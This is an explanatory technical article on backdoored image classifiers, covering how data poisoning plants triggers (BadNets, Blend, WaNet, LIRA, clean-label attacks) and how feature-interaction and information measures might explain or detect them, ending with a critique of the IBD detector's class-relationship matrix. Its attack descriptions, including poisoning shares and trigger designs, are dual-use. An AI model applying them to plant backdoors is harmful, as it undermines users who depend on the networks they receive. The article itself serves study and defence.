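# Feature interactions and information measures as explanations of backdoored classifiers

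## Backdoored classifiers and the claim that features of other classes cooperate

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as types of traffic sign or the ten handwritten digits. A backdoored classifier does this normally unless the picture contains a trigger, which is a pattern or alteration that an attacker chose in advance. When the trigger is present, the classifier predicts a target class that the attacker also chose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack on neural networks in *BadNets*. They considered customers who send training out to a cloud provider or download a trained network, and who can check little beyond its accuracy on their own test pictures. A backdoored network passes that check because the test pictures do not contain the trigger.

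Much of the research since then has developed new attacks and new ways to detect them. Some researchers study the narrower question of what a backdoor changes inside the network. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *IBD*, a paper on backdoor detection, claimed that the features of the other classes start to help the target class. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of how a classifier gets from features to a prediction.

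### From features to a prediction

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants (biases) and applies a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations, and they feed the next layer. Training consists of many small adjustments to the weights and biases that bring the predictions closer to the known labels of the training images. The activations that feed the last layer are the penultimate features, $h_1, h_2, \dots$ The last layer is linear, and for each class $c$ it computes a score, the logit:

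$$z_c = \sum_j w_{cj} h_j + b_c$$

Here $w_{cj}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias of that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The prediction is the class with the largest logit.

One of the networks that Gu and colleagues attacked classifies American traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. Suppose it had only three penultimate features, which respond to a red octagon, numerals and a yellow diamond. A photograph of a stop sign might give them the values 3, 1 and 0, with the 1 arising because the lettering looks a little like numerals. Let each feature have a weight of 2 for its own class and −1 for the other two, and leave out the biases. The stop logit is then 6 − 1 − 0 = 5, the speed-limit logit is −3 + 2 − 0 = −1, and the warning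 logit is −3 − 1 + 0 = −4. Softmax gives the stop class a probability of 99.7%. A feature's contribution to a logit is its value times its weight, so the octagon feature contributes +6 to the stop logit and −3 to the speed-limit logit. The real network had 4,096 penultimate features, and there is no guarantee that any of them has such a clear meaning.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers can tamper with a network's weights directly, but they usually tamper with its training data instead. Gu and colleagues picked a random share of the training images, added copies with the trigger, labeled the copies as the target class, and trained the network on the resulting data. In their first experiment, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. They tried all 90 pairs of source class (the true digit) and target class. The error on clean digits rose by at most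 0.17 percentage points, and the network assigned more than 99.9% of the triggered digits to the target class.

The triggers for the traffic signs were stickers the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. A customer who looked only at this average would have missed the loss in the target class, where accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to between 76.3% and 84.7%.

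The poisoned share can be tiny. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images (0.15%) were enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 photographs of faces. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, explain that a small share makes the backdoor harder to plant but leaves normal performance almost unchanged, while a large share strengthens the backdoor but may reduce normal performance. In their experiments, the size of the trigger mattered more than the poisoned share.

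The standard measure of a backdoor attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class, but the formula in a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes every test image. With ten classes of equal size, an accurate network without a backdoor would therefore score about 10% under the survey's formula.

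### Labels, source classes and kinds of trigger

The attacks described so far use dirty-label poisoning, in which poisoned images from other classes carry the label of the target class. Someone inspecting the training set may notice a truck labeled "bird". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that belong to the target class and keeps their labels.

Clean-label poisoning usually fails if the attacker only adds the trigger. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class in CIFAR-10 this way, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird by its ordinary features, so it can fit the poisoned images without learning the trigger. Their label-consistent attack therefore also changes the poisoned images slightly, so that they are harder to classify but still look correctly labelled to a person. With 75 such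 images, the more effective version of the attack exceeded 50% success for half of the classes. The changes can introduce faint features of a wrong class, which matters for the claim of Xu and colleagues.

Backdoors also differ in which images the trigger works on. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) calls a backdoor source-agnostic if the trigger works on inputs of any class, and source-specific if it works only on inputs from classes the attacker selected. Most defences address source-agnostic backdoors, and many fail against source-specific ones. To make a trigger source-specific, the trainer also adds it to images of the remaining classes and keeps their correct labels, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called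 TrojAI. The network then has to combine the trigger with the class of the object. Some attacks have no single target class. In an "all-to-all" attack, the network assigns triggered images of each class to the next class on the list.

Triggers have also become harder to see. "BadNets" now refers to the original recipe, a visible patch with dirty labels. The Blend attack of Chen and colleagues lays a faint pattern, such as a cartoon or random noise, over the whole image. WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern. People who tried to tell its images from untouched ones were wrong 28% of the time, against less than 8% for the older attacks in the same test. WaNet also trains the network on randomly warped images with correct labels, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor. LIRA, by Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), trains a second network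 together with the classifier to generate the trigger, a nearly invisible change that differs from image to image. LIRA requires the attacker to control the whole training process.

### Why other classes' features might support the target

When an attack uses dirty labels and a source-agnostic trigger, the poisoned images in the target class come from across the data set. For example, a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" still shows a red octagon. Xu and colleagues argue that the target class's training images therefore contain ordinary features of that class, features of the trigger, and "disturbing features" from the original content of the poisoned images. In their account, training links all three more strongly to the target class, so features typical of one class raise the logit of another. They describe this as a cooperative relationship, which can be called cross-class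 cooperation.

We can extend the traffic-sign example with a fourth penultimate feature that is 4 when a sticker is present and 0 otherwise, and that has no weight for "stop". The table gives the contributions to the speed-limit logit in three imaginary networks for the same photograph of a stop sign.

| Contribution to the speed-limit logit | No backdoor | Backdoor: trigger outweighs the octagon | Backdoor: octagon cooperates |
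|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | −3 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Numerals | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Yellow diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sticker, when present | 0 | +8 | +2 |
| Speed-limit logit without sticker | −1 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Speed-limit logit with sticker | −1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Stop logit, with or without sticker | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both backdoored networks classify the clean sign correctly and the triggered one as a speed-limit sign, so they can't be told apart from their predictions alone. In one network, the octagon still counts against "speed limit", and the sticker outweighs it. In the other, the octagon counts toward "speed limit", so a modest contribution from the sticker is enough to change the classification.

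Training would not obviously produce the cooperating network, because the clean stop signs are still in the training set with the label "stop", and they push down the octagon's weight for "speed limit". In the CIFAR-10 attack with 75 poisoned images, there are about 600 clean images of other classes for each poisoned one. This ratio alone does not show which network training will produce, because training gives more weight to images that the network currently gets wrong, and at the start these are likely to include the poisoned ones.

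Early observations of backdoored networks are consistent with more than one explanation. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. This suggests that the networks have a separate trigger detector alongside intact features of the stop sign. It does not show how the later layers weigh those features, which is how the two backdoored networks in the table differ.

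Turner and colleagues tracked the network's error on their poisoned images during training. The error was low with the trigger but stayed high throughout when the trigger was removed from the same images. So the rest of the image was not enough for the network to predict the target class, and the network relied heavily on the trigger. This rules out a very strong form of cooperation but not the mild form in the table, where the network also classifies the clean stop sign as a stop sign. When they poisoned every training image of the target class, the network misclassified the whole class once the trigger was absent. Under those extreme conditions the trigger had displaced the ordinary features of the class, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training strengthens every available feature.

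A third possibility is that the trigger changes the features before they reach the last layer. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, traced clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images through four layers of an 18-layer network. The triggered images started among the clean ones, moved away from them in the middle layers and rejoined them near the end. If the features of a triggered stop sign already resemble those of a speed-limit sign at the penultimate layer, few of the octagon's features remain there to cooperate with others. This evidence is only a hint, because it comes from a two-dimensional map for one attack.

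Two questions therefore need separate answers: whether cross-class cooperation arises in backdoored networks and carries the trigger's effect, and whether measuring it can show that someone has tampered with a network. Confirming the first would not establish the second, because classes that resemble each other share features in clean networks too. Even if cooperation doesn't carry the trigger's effect, the measurement could still separate clean from backdoored networks for reasons other than the one its inventors gave.

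### Detecting a poisoned model and detecting a poisoned input

"Detection" refers to two tasks. Model detection means checking whether a network contains a backdoor, ideally before anyone uses it. Input detection means checking whether a particular image contains a trigger, and Le and colleagues compare it to a firewall around a network already in service. Papers do not always divide defences this way. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), for example, groups screening incoming images with cleaning training data as "data-level" defences, and contrasts both with defences that examine or repair the model.

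TrojAI concentrated on model detection because organisations often acquire networks without seeing the training data. Its testers trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look much like a backdoored one, so a detector may flag it even though it is clean. The false positive rate, the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags, therefore matters as much as the share of backdoors it finds.

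An input detector may examine an image that contains the trigger. A model detector usually has only the network and perhaps some clean images, so it can only detect effects that appear without the trigger. In the table's backdoored network where the octagon cooperates, a clean photograph of a stop sign yields a speed-limit logit of 3.5 instead of −1, a difference that a defender who has never seen the sticker could notice. In the other backdoored network, the trigger merely outweighs the octagon, and the logits on clean images are the same as in the network without a backdoor. A source-specific trigger would make detection harder even if cooperation occurs, since only the features of the source classes would need to cooperate, and averaging over all classes would make the effect look smaller.

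## How interactions between features are defined and measured

The two backdoored traffic-sign networks in the previous section make the same predictions and can be distinguished only by the octagon's contribution. Real networks have no table of clearly named features that lists such contributions, so researchers have to infer them from the network's outputs on altered inputs or from statistics over many inputs. Game-theoretic measures use altered inputs and treat the parts of one input as players in a game whose reward is a logit. Information-theoretic measures use statistics over a whole data set to express how well some variables predict another. Both kinds of measure separate what each feature does by itself from what features do only together, but they define that separation differently.

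### Sharing out a logit among features

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a reward $v(S)$ to every group $S$ of players. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the reward among them. Let the players join one at a time, and note how much the reward changes when player $i$ arrives. The average of this change over all possible joining orders is the player's Shapley value:

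$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $i$. Shapley values are popular because they are the only division that meets four conditions. The values must sum to the total reward, and interchangeable players must receive the same value. A player who adds the same amount to every group must receive that amount, and when two games are added together, each player's values must add up too.

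Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020) applied this to neural networks in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*. Their players are parts of an input, such as image patches or words. To compute $v(S)$, they replace every part outside $S$ with a baseline value of zero and take the logit of the true class. For a backdoor, the logit of the target class is a more useful choice of $v(S)$.

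They then defined the interaction between two players. Suppose $i$ and $j$ always join together, so that they count as a single player $[ij]$. The interaction is the Shapley value of this joint player, minus the value of $i$ in a game without $j$, minus the value of $j$ in a game without $i$. If there are no other players, each of these three games has only one participant, whose value is simply its reward minus the reward of the empty game:

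$$B(ij) = [v(ij) - v(\varnothing)] - [v(i) - v(\varnothing)] - [v(j) - v(\varnothing)] = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\varnothing)$$

A positive result means that the two parts raise the logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. With more players, the last expression has to be worked out in the presence of every possible group $S$ of the others, which is called the context:

$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = v(Sij) - v(Si) - v(Sj) + v(S)$$

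Here $Sij$ is the context with both players added, and $Si$ and $Sj$ are the context with only $i$ or only $j$ added. The interaction is the average of $\Delta v$, first over all contexts of the same size and then over the sizes.

### Two triggers with different interactions

The table applies the two-player formula to two imaginary backdoored networks. The players are the trigger and a feature of the source class, such as the red octagon, and the reward is the target logit. In both networks, the logit of the true class is 5 when the source feature is present and 0 otherwise, so both predict the target class when the source feature and the trigger are present together.

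| Target logit with | Trigger that works on any image | Trigger that needs the source feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 | 0 |
| Source feature only | −2 | −2 |
| Trigger only | 8 | 1 |
| Both parts | 6 | 7 |
| **Interaction** | 6 − (−2) − 8 + 0 = **0** | 7 − (−2) − 1 + 0 = **8** |
| Shapley value of the source feature | −2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of the trigger | 8 | 5 |

In the first network, the trigger adds 8 to the target logit whether or not the octagon is present, so the backdoor is strong but the interaction between trigger and image is zero. In the second network, the trigger adds 1 without the octagon and 9 with it. This backdoor is source-specific, and the interaction accounts for 8 of the 9. A search for unusual interactions between trigger and image could therefore miss backdoors like the first, which are the most common kind, even when the attack works well.

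In the second network, the octagon's Shapley value is +2, although the octagon alone lowers the target logit by 2. The Shapley value gives each player half of the interaction, and that half is 4 logit units here. A positive Shapley value for a source-class feature in a triggered image is therefore weak evidence of cross-class cooperation, since the feature may lower the target logit in every image that lacks the trigger.

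Cooperation can also occur without interaction. In the cooperating traffic-sign network of the previous section, the octagon contributes 1.5 to the speed-limit logit and the sticker contributes 2. Together they contribute 3.5, so the interaction is zero. Penultimate features never interact in their effect on a logit, in clean or backdoored networks, because the last layer adds up their contributions. Interactions can arise only between parts of the input or between activations in earlier layers, because these still pass through non-linear functions. Xu and colleagues adapted this kind of measure to relationships between classes, so it matters for their claim whether a high score reflects contributions or interactions.

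The measured interaction also depends on which output is used. With only two classes, softmax turns the logits of the first network into target probabilities of 0.5 with neither part, 0.001 with the octagon, 0.9997 with the trigger and 0.73 with both. The same formula now gives an interaction of 0.23 instead of 0, even though the network is unchanged, because softmax is non-linear. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the score before softmax.

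### Groups of more than two features

A real trigger may cover several image patches, as the octagon does. Zhang and colleagues extend their definition to a group of any size by treating the whole group as one player and subtracting the value that each member has without the others. The result is a sum, which can mislead because opposing effects partly cancel. Four players form 11 groups of two or more, and some of these may raise the logit while others lower it. Zhang and colleagues therefore find the split into coalitions that gives the highest total and the split that gives the lowest, and report the difference.

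Harsanyi interactions, named after the economist John Harsanyi, keep all these groups apart. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the interaction of a group $S$ as

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\big[v(T) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

This is the joint effect of the group minus the interactions of all the smaller groups inside it. For a pair, it equals the two-player formula above. Researchers also call it an AND interaction because it takes effect only if every member of the group is present. The output for any masked version of the input is exactly $v(\varnothing)$ plus the interactions of all groups with no masked members. Dividing each interaction equally among the members of its group and adding up a player's shares gives that player's Shapley value.

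Suppose the sticker in the first network consists of two halves, and the network responds only to the complete sticker. The octagon still contributes −2. The Harsanyi interaction of the two halves is 8, and every group that includes the octagon and at least one half of the sticker has an interaction of 0. An analyst looking for strong interactions in the triggered image would find the one between the halves, but it lies inside the trigger and gives no information about whether features of other classes help the target. Suppose instead that the target logit is 8 if the octagon and both halves are present, and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero Harsanyi interaction is then the one among all three, and it equals 8.

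*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-order interactions by averaging $\Delta v$ for a pair of players separately at each context size $m$, called the order. In the three-part example, the interaction between the octagon and one half of the sticker is 0 at order 0, when the other half is missing, and 8 at order 1. The ordinary Shapley interaction is the average of the two, 4. The term "order" can be confusing because for Harsanyi interactions it means the number of players in the group.

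### Which interactions networks learn

With $n$ players there are $2^n$ groups, so a list of all Harsanyi interactions would be no help as an explanation if most of them mattered. Ren and colleagues proved that only a small number can matter if three conditions hold:

- Groups above some size $M$ have no interaction.
- On average, the output rises as more of the input is visible.
- The output does not fall too steeply when parts are hidden. If $m$ visible parts give a certain average output, then a smaller number $m'$ must give at least $(m'/m)^p$ of it, for some constant $p$.

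The number of groups of a given size whose interaction exceeds a threshold $\tau$ then grows at most in proportion to $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta|)$. Here $\delta$ is a correction term, and $\eta$ is the share of the interactions left after positive and negative ones cancel. If they cancel almost completely, the bound becomes very loose.

Ren and colleagues tested this on three language models, with ten words from each sentence as players. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, an average of 29 to 51 were more than 5% as strong as the strongest one. The theoretical bound was 184 to 293, so the interactions were sparser than the proof requires. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The remaining sentences also had sparse interactions, which the theorem doesn't explain. Ren and colleagues also list exceptions, such as a network that decides whether a sequence contains an odd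 or even number of ones.

A triggered image can easily violate the second condition. Ren and colleagues measure the output as the log-odds of the true class, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other classes. For the first network in the table, again with only two classes, this is 0 with neither part visible, 7 with the octagon, −8 with the trigger and −1 with both. The average falls from 0 to −0.5 and then to −1 as more becomes visible. If the output is instead the log-odds of the target class, all signs reverse, so the average rises and the condition holds. The theorem may therefore apply to a backdoored network for the target class but not for the true class of the same image. Ren and colleagues expect sparsity in well-trained networks generally, so it would not be a sign of tampering anyway.

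Two studies from 2025 examine which interactions training favours. Deng and colleagues measured pairs of input variables in image, text, point-cloud and tabular classifiers. The interactions were strong when almost none or almost all of the other variables were present, and weak in between. This pattern appeared early in training and persisted. Their explanation is that a middle-sized context can take many different forms, so the training signals from these contexts tend to cancel. They derive that the strength with which a network learns order $m$ is proportional to

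$$\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}$$

With 12 variables, there is one context of size 0, 252 of size 5 and one of size 10. By the formula, the learning strength at order 5 is about 3% of that at order 0, and at order 10 it is about 9%. The derivation assumes that the training signals for $\Delta v$ average to zero over all pairs and contexts. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replaced the number of variables with a much smaller "effective" number, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

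Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, counted the players in each interaction instead. They call an interaction generalisable if it is frequent in both the training and test data. Networks learned mostly small interactions while their training and test errors were still close. Once the gap widened, the new interactions were mostly medium-sized. Adding random noise to a trained network's weights also produced medium-sized interactions. Cheng and colleagues stress that this is a general trend and can't show whether a particular interaction generalises.

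The two studies appear to disagree about interactions of intermediate order because they aggregate them differently. Deng and colleagues average over pairs, whereas Cheng and colleagues sum over all groups of a given size. Ten players form 252 groups of five but only 10 groups of one, so the sum for groups of five can be large even if each interaction is weak.

A prediction about backdoors is hard to derive from either study. A trigger's interactions recur in triggered test images and never in clean ones, so whether they count as generalisable depends on the test set. A planted interaction would also barely change an average over all pairs, since an image of 256 patches has 32,640 pairs. Ren and colleagues list adversarial robustness, the transfer of adversarial attacks between networks, and generalisation as uses of these interactions. Deng and colleagues add the separation of features,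 but neither list includes poisoned models.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A player in a game can stay at home, but a network always needs a complete image. Something has to fill the place of the missing feature, and the choice can change the result completely. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give an example with two inputs, $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$, and the function

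$$f = w\,(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$$

The natural baselines are 2 and 3, because setting either input to its baseline makes the product zero. The only effect is then an interaction of $w$ between the inputs, and each input has a Shapley value of $0.5w$. If both baselines are changed to 1 while the function and the input values stay the same, the interaction becomes $6w$, the inputs gain separate effects of $-4w$ and $-3w$, and their Shapley values become $-w$ and 0.

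Masking part of an image with a black or grey patch can create new edges, and blurring it leaves coarse shapes visible. Ren, Zhou and colleagues scored several baselines by how much interaction strength the masking left or created, so lower scores are better. On handwritten digits, replacing pixels with zero scored 1.17 and replacing them with their average scored 0.30. On CIFAR-10, zero did better than the average, at 0.66 against 0.80. A baseline that they trained did best on both datasets, at 0.22 and 0.12, though they had designed it to meet this criterion.

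Backdoors also complicate masking. The network may respond to a square mask on a traffic sign as it would to a sticker. A researcher who has the trigger can use the image without it as the baseline, but the octagon of a stop sign has no equally obvious baseline. A trigger like WaNet's, which warps the image, has no separate patch to mask.

Exact computation quickly becomes infeasible as the number of players grows. Ten players require 1,024 masked inputs. Zhang and colleagues divided images into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, which has about $10^{77}$ possible masks, so they had to rely on samples. The alternative is to use fewer, larger patches, but a small trigger then shares its patch with part of the picture, and the interaction between the two can't be measured because they count as one player.

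### Mutual information, redundancy and synergy

Information theory starts from uncertainty. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, review the standard definitions. The entropy of a variable $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

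$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

It is zero only if the two are independent. Two variables can also be taken together, and $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is what both jointly reveal about $Y$. This total does not show how the information is distributed. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed splitting it into four parts, a method known as partial information decomposition. The redundant part is available from either variable, each variable may have a unique part, and the synergistic part is available only from both together:

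$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{redundant}$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = \text{unique}_2 + \text{redundant}$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{redundant} + \text{synergistic}$$

Subtracting the first two lines from the third leaves synergy minus redundancy. Many authors have called this net figure "synergy", but redundancy can cancel out synergy in it. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the target consists of three random bits. One variable contains the first bit, the second bit and an encrypted version of the third. The other contains the second bit and the encryption key. The first bit is unique information, the second is redundant and the third is synergistic. The variables provide 3 bits together, and 2 and 1 separately, so the net figure is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0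 even though there is one bit of synergy.

The XOR gate with two fair random bits as inputs is one of the two standard test cases. Its output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Knowing one input leaves the output as uncertain as before, so each input alone provides 0 bits of information about it. Both inputs together determine the output and provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

The output of AND is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Its entropy is 0.811 bits, and knowing both inputs removes all of it. If only one input is known, the output is certain when that input is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each input alone provides 0.311 bits. The net figure is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. An idealised source-specific backdoor has the same logic, since it responds only if the source class and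 the trigger occur together.

### The disagreement about redundancy

The three equations contain four unknowns, so one of the parts has to be defined before the others can be calculated. Experts disagree about how much redundancy the AND gate has. Griffith and Koch (2011), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, argue that two independent inputs have nothing in common and therefore can't be redundant. Williams and Beer's original definition gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits, as does the definition in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). That paper attributes the redundancy to the gate's mechanism, not to overlap between the inputs. Intuitively, a 0 at either input is enough to determine the output.

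| AND gate, in bits | Griffith and Koch | Williams and Beer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0.311 |
| Unique to each input | 0.311 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.811 | 0.811 |

The same gate's synergy is more than twice as large under the second definition. A claim that a backdoor "creates synergy" is therefore incomplete without either the definition used or a statement that the claim refers only to the net figure.

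Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus. An early objection to Williams and Beer was that their measure gives one bit of redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent bits, although neither bit carries information about the other. Fixing this problem tends to create another. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no definition can make the parts non-negative, unchanged when a variable's values are renamed, and consistent with the chain rule all at once, though mutual information has all three properties. Under the chain rule, the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other once the first is known.

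The number of parts is a further obstacle, rising from 4 for two variables to 18 for three. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, put it at 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. They still applied the method to small image classifiers by analysing samples of neurons and by grouping neurons. On average, fewer neurons were needed to obtain a piece of information about the class in later layers, and fewer as training went on. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend similar shortcuts, such as analysing only pairs or triplets, which misses any synergy among larger groups, or reporting only the net balance between synergy and redundancy, which no longer separates the two as the decomposition was meant to do. Mutual information in a network is also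 difficult to estimate in the first place.

Halder and colleagues studied the case closest to a trigger. In their photographs of birds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. They propose measuring this risk by the background's unique information, which is the information about the label that the background has and the bird lacks. In this data set, the background's unique information was much larger than any information in the bird, and it fell sharply when they reweighted the data to correct the imbalance. When they mixed the backgrounds to varying degrees, lower unique information went with higher accuracy on the worst-classified group. The method requires someone to separate the background from the bird beforehand, and a defender can't separate an unknown trigger from the rest of an image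 in this way.

The amount of unique information also seems unlikely to predict a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 attack with 75 dirty-label images, the trigger occurs in 0.15% of the training set, so it provides on average only about 0.005 bits of the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes. The attack still succeeds because the trigger completely determines the label in the few images that contain it.

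### One network, two answers

A game-theoretic interaction is calculated for a single input, such as a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker, and has the unit of the output, usually logits. Synergy is calculated over a distribution of inputs and measured in bits. It has no value for a single photograph, and it changes with the data even if the network stays the same. If the trigger in the AND gate example occurs in 1% of the images instead of half, the joint information drops from 0.811 to 0.045 bits and the net figure from 0.189 to 0.005, but the target logit of any given triggered image doesn't change.

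The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results for the same network. Suppose the reward is the target logit's lead over the runner-up, and that it equals −3 with neither the source feature nor the trigger, −1 with either one alone and +1 with both. The effects add up, so the interaction is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + (−3) = 0. But the threshold that turns logits into a prediction makes the network predict the target class only if both are present. This is the AND rule, and with fair bits the net figure is 0.189 bits in favour of synergy, even though the underlying scores are additive.

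XOR is a more extreme case. The lead must be positive when exactly one of the parts is present and negative when both or neither are. The interaction formula then gives a negative result whatever the exact numbers are, which game theorists would read as the two parts working against each other. Yet the synergy is a full bit. The same parts can therefore count as cooperating under one measure and conflicting under the other, so a positive value for one measure can't confirm a claim about the other.

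Mutual information and the interaction formula both require images containing the trigger to measure its effect directly. In a clean data set the trigger never varies, so its mutual information with the prediction is zero. Without a triggered image, two of the four terms in the interaction formula are missing.

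## The class-relationship matrix of Xu et al. and its tests

Xu and colleagues wanted to derive a detector from an explanation of how backdoors work. They argued that earlier defences relied on experience with known triggers and failed when attackers changed the form of the trigger. In their explanation, features of other classes start to cooperate with the target class, and they adapted the Shapley interaction of Zhang and colleagues to measure this. For detection, they used a much simpler score, a sum of logits. The explanation and the detector need separate scrutiny because the explanation is about interactions, while the published detection rates come from the logits.

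### From two images to a matrix

In Xu et al.'s account, training raises the weight from a feature to a class if the feature is common in that class's images and lowers it if the feature is rare there. Each class ends up with positive features, which support it, and negative features, which count against it. Two classes that share many positive features tend to cooperate. They compete if the positive features of one are negative features of the other. Xu et al. illustrate this with a tiny network whose weights all start at 0.1. After one training image from each of two classes, class 0 has a positive relationship with one feature and a negative one with the other. In a backdoored network, they expect most features to have a positive relationship with the target class.

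The measurement has seven steps:

1. Take one image from class $k_1$ and one from class $k_2$, and run both through the network as far as the penultimate features. ResNet-18, the 18-layer network that Xu and colleagues used most, has 512 of them.
2. Split each image's features into two halves, features 1 to 256 and features 257 to 512.
3. Swap halves between the images. One new set has the first half from image one and the second half from image two, and the other set has the remaining halves. Each set is again a complete list of 512 features.
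4. Treat each set as a game between its two halves, with the logit of $k_1$ as the reward, and compute the halves' Shapley values.
5. Combine these into a relationship value. A positive value means that the two classes cooperate, and a negative one that they compete.
6. Do this for every pair of classes to fill a matrix $M$ with $k$ rows and $k$ columns, where $k$ is the number of classes.
7. Add up the values for each class. If a sum exceeds a bound $b$, the network counts as backdoored and that class as the target.

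Xu and colleagues give the relationship value in step 5 as

$$B(S_{k_1}, S_{k_2}) = \sum \phi(s \mid S') - [\phi(i \mid S) + \phi(j \mid S)]$$

where $\phi$ is the Shapley value. They do not define $S'$, or say which halves $i$, $j$ and $s$ stand for.

Step 7 has a smaller ambiguity. The text describes summing the columns of the matrix, but the formula, $r_i = \sum_j M_{ij}$, sums row $i$. The two sums differ because the reward depends on class order. The entry in the stop row and speed-limit column uses the stop logit, while the entry in the speed-limit row and stop column uses the speed-limit logit. The row sum fits the claim better because it collects the effects of every class's features on a single logit.

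### The reported relationship values

Xu and colleagues ran their tests on three data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They used a small four-layer network for MNIST and ResNet-18 for the other two. The attacks were BadNets, WaNet and LIRA, all with success rates of at least 98%. The table gives the mean relationship values. For the backdoored networks, the first number is for the target class and the second is for the other classes.

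| Data set | Clean networks | BadNets | WaNet | LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.7 | 85.7 / 33.2 | 114.8 / 32.9 | 122.5 / 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.6 | 108.3 / 46.5 | 182.4 / 50.2 | 212.9 / 49.5 |
| GTSRB | 43.7 | 93.8 / 45.8 | 149.2 / 44.7 | 196.5 / 46.0 |

For all nine combinations of data set and attack, the target class scores 2.0 to 4.3 times as high as the other classes of the same networks. The other classes stay within 2.3 points of the clean networks, so the backdoor changes the score almost only for the target class.

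These are averages, though, and Xu et al. do not report how widely the values vary. A detector has to distinguish the target class from the class with the highest relationship values in a clean network, and those values may be well above the mean. In CIFAR-10, for example, cats and dogs look alike, so they might well have a high relationship value in a clean network.

The differences between the attacks are also hard to explain. LIRA's value for the target class is about twice that of BadNets on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Xu and colleagues trace the cooperation to the original content of the poisoned images, which all three attacks put into the target class. Different shares of poisoned images might account for the gap, but Xu and colleagues do not report them.

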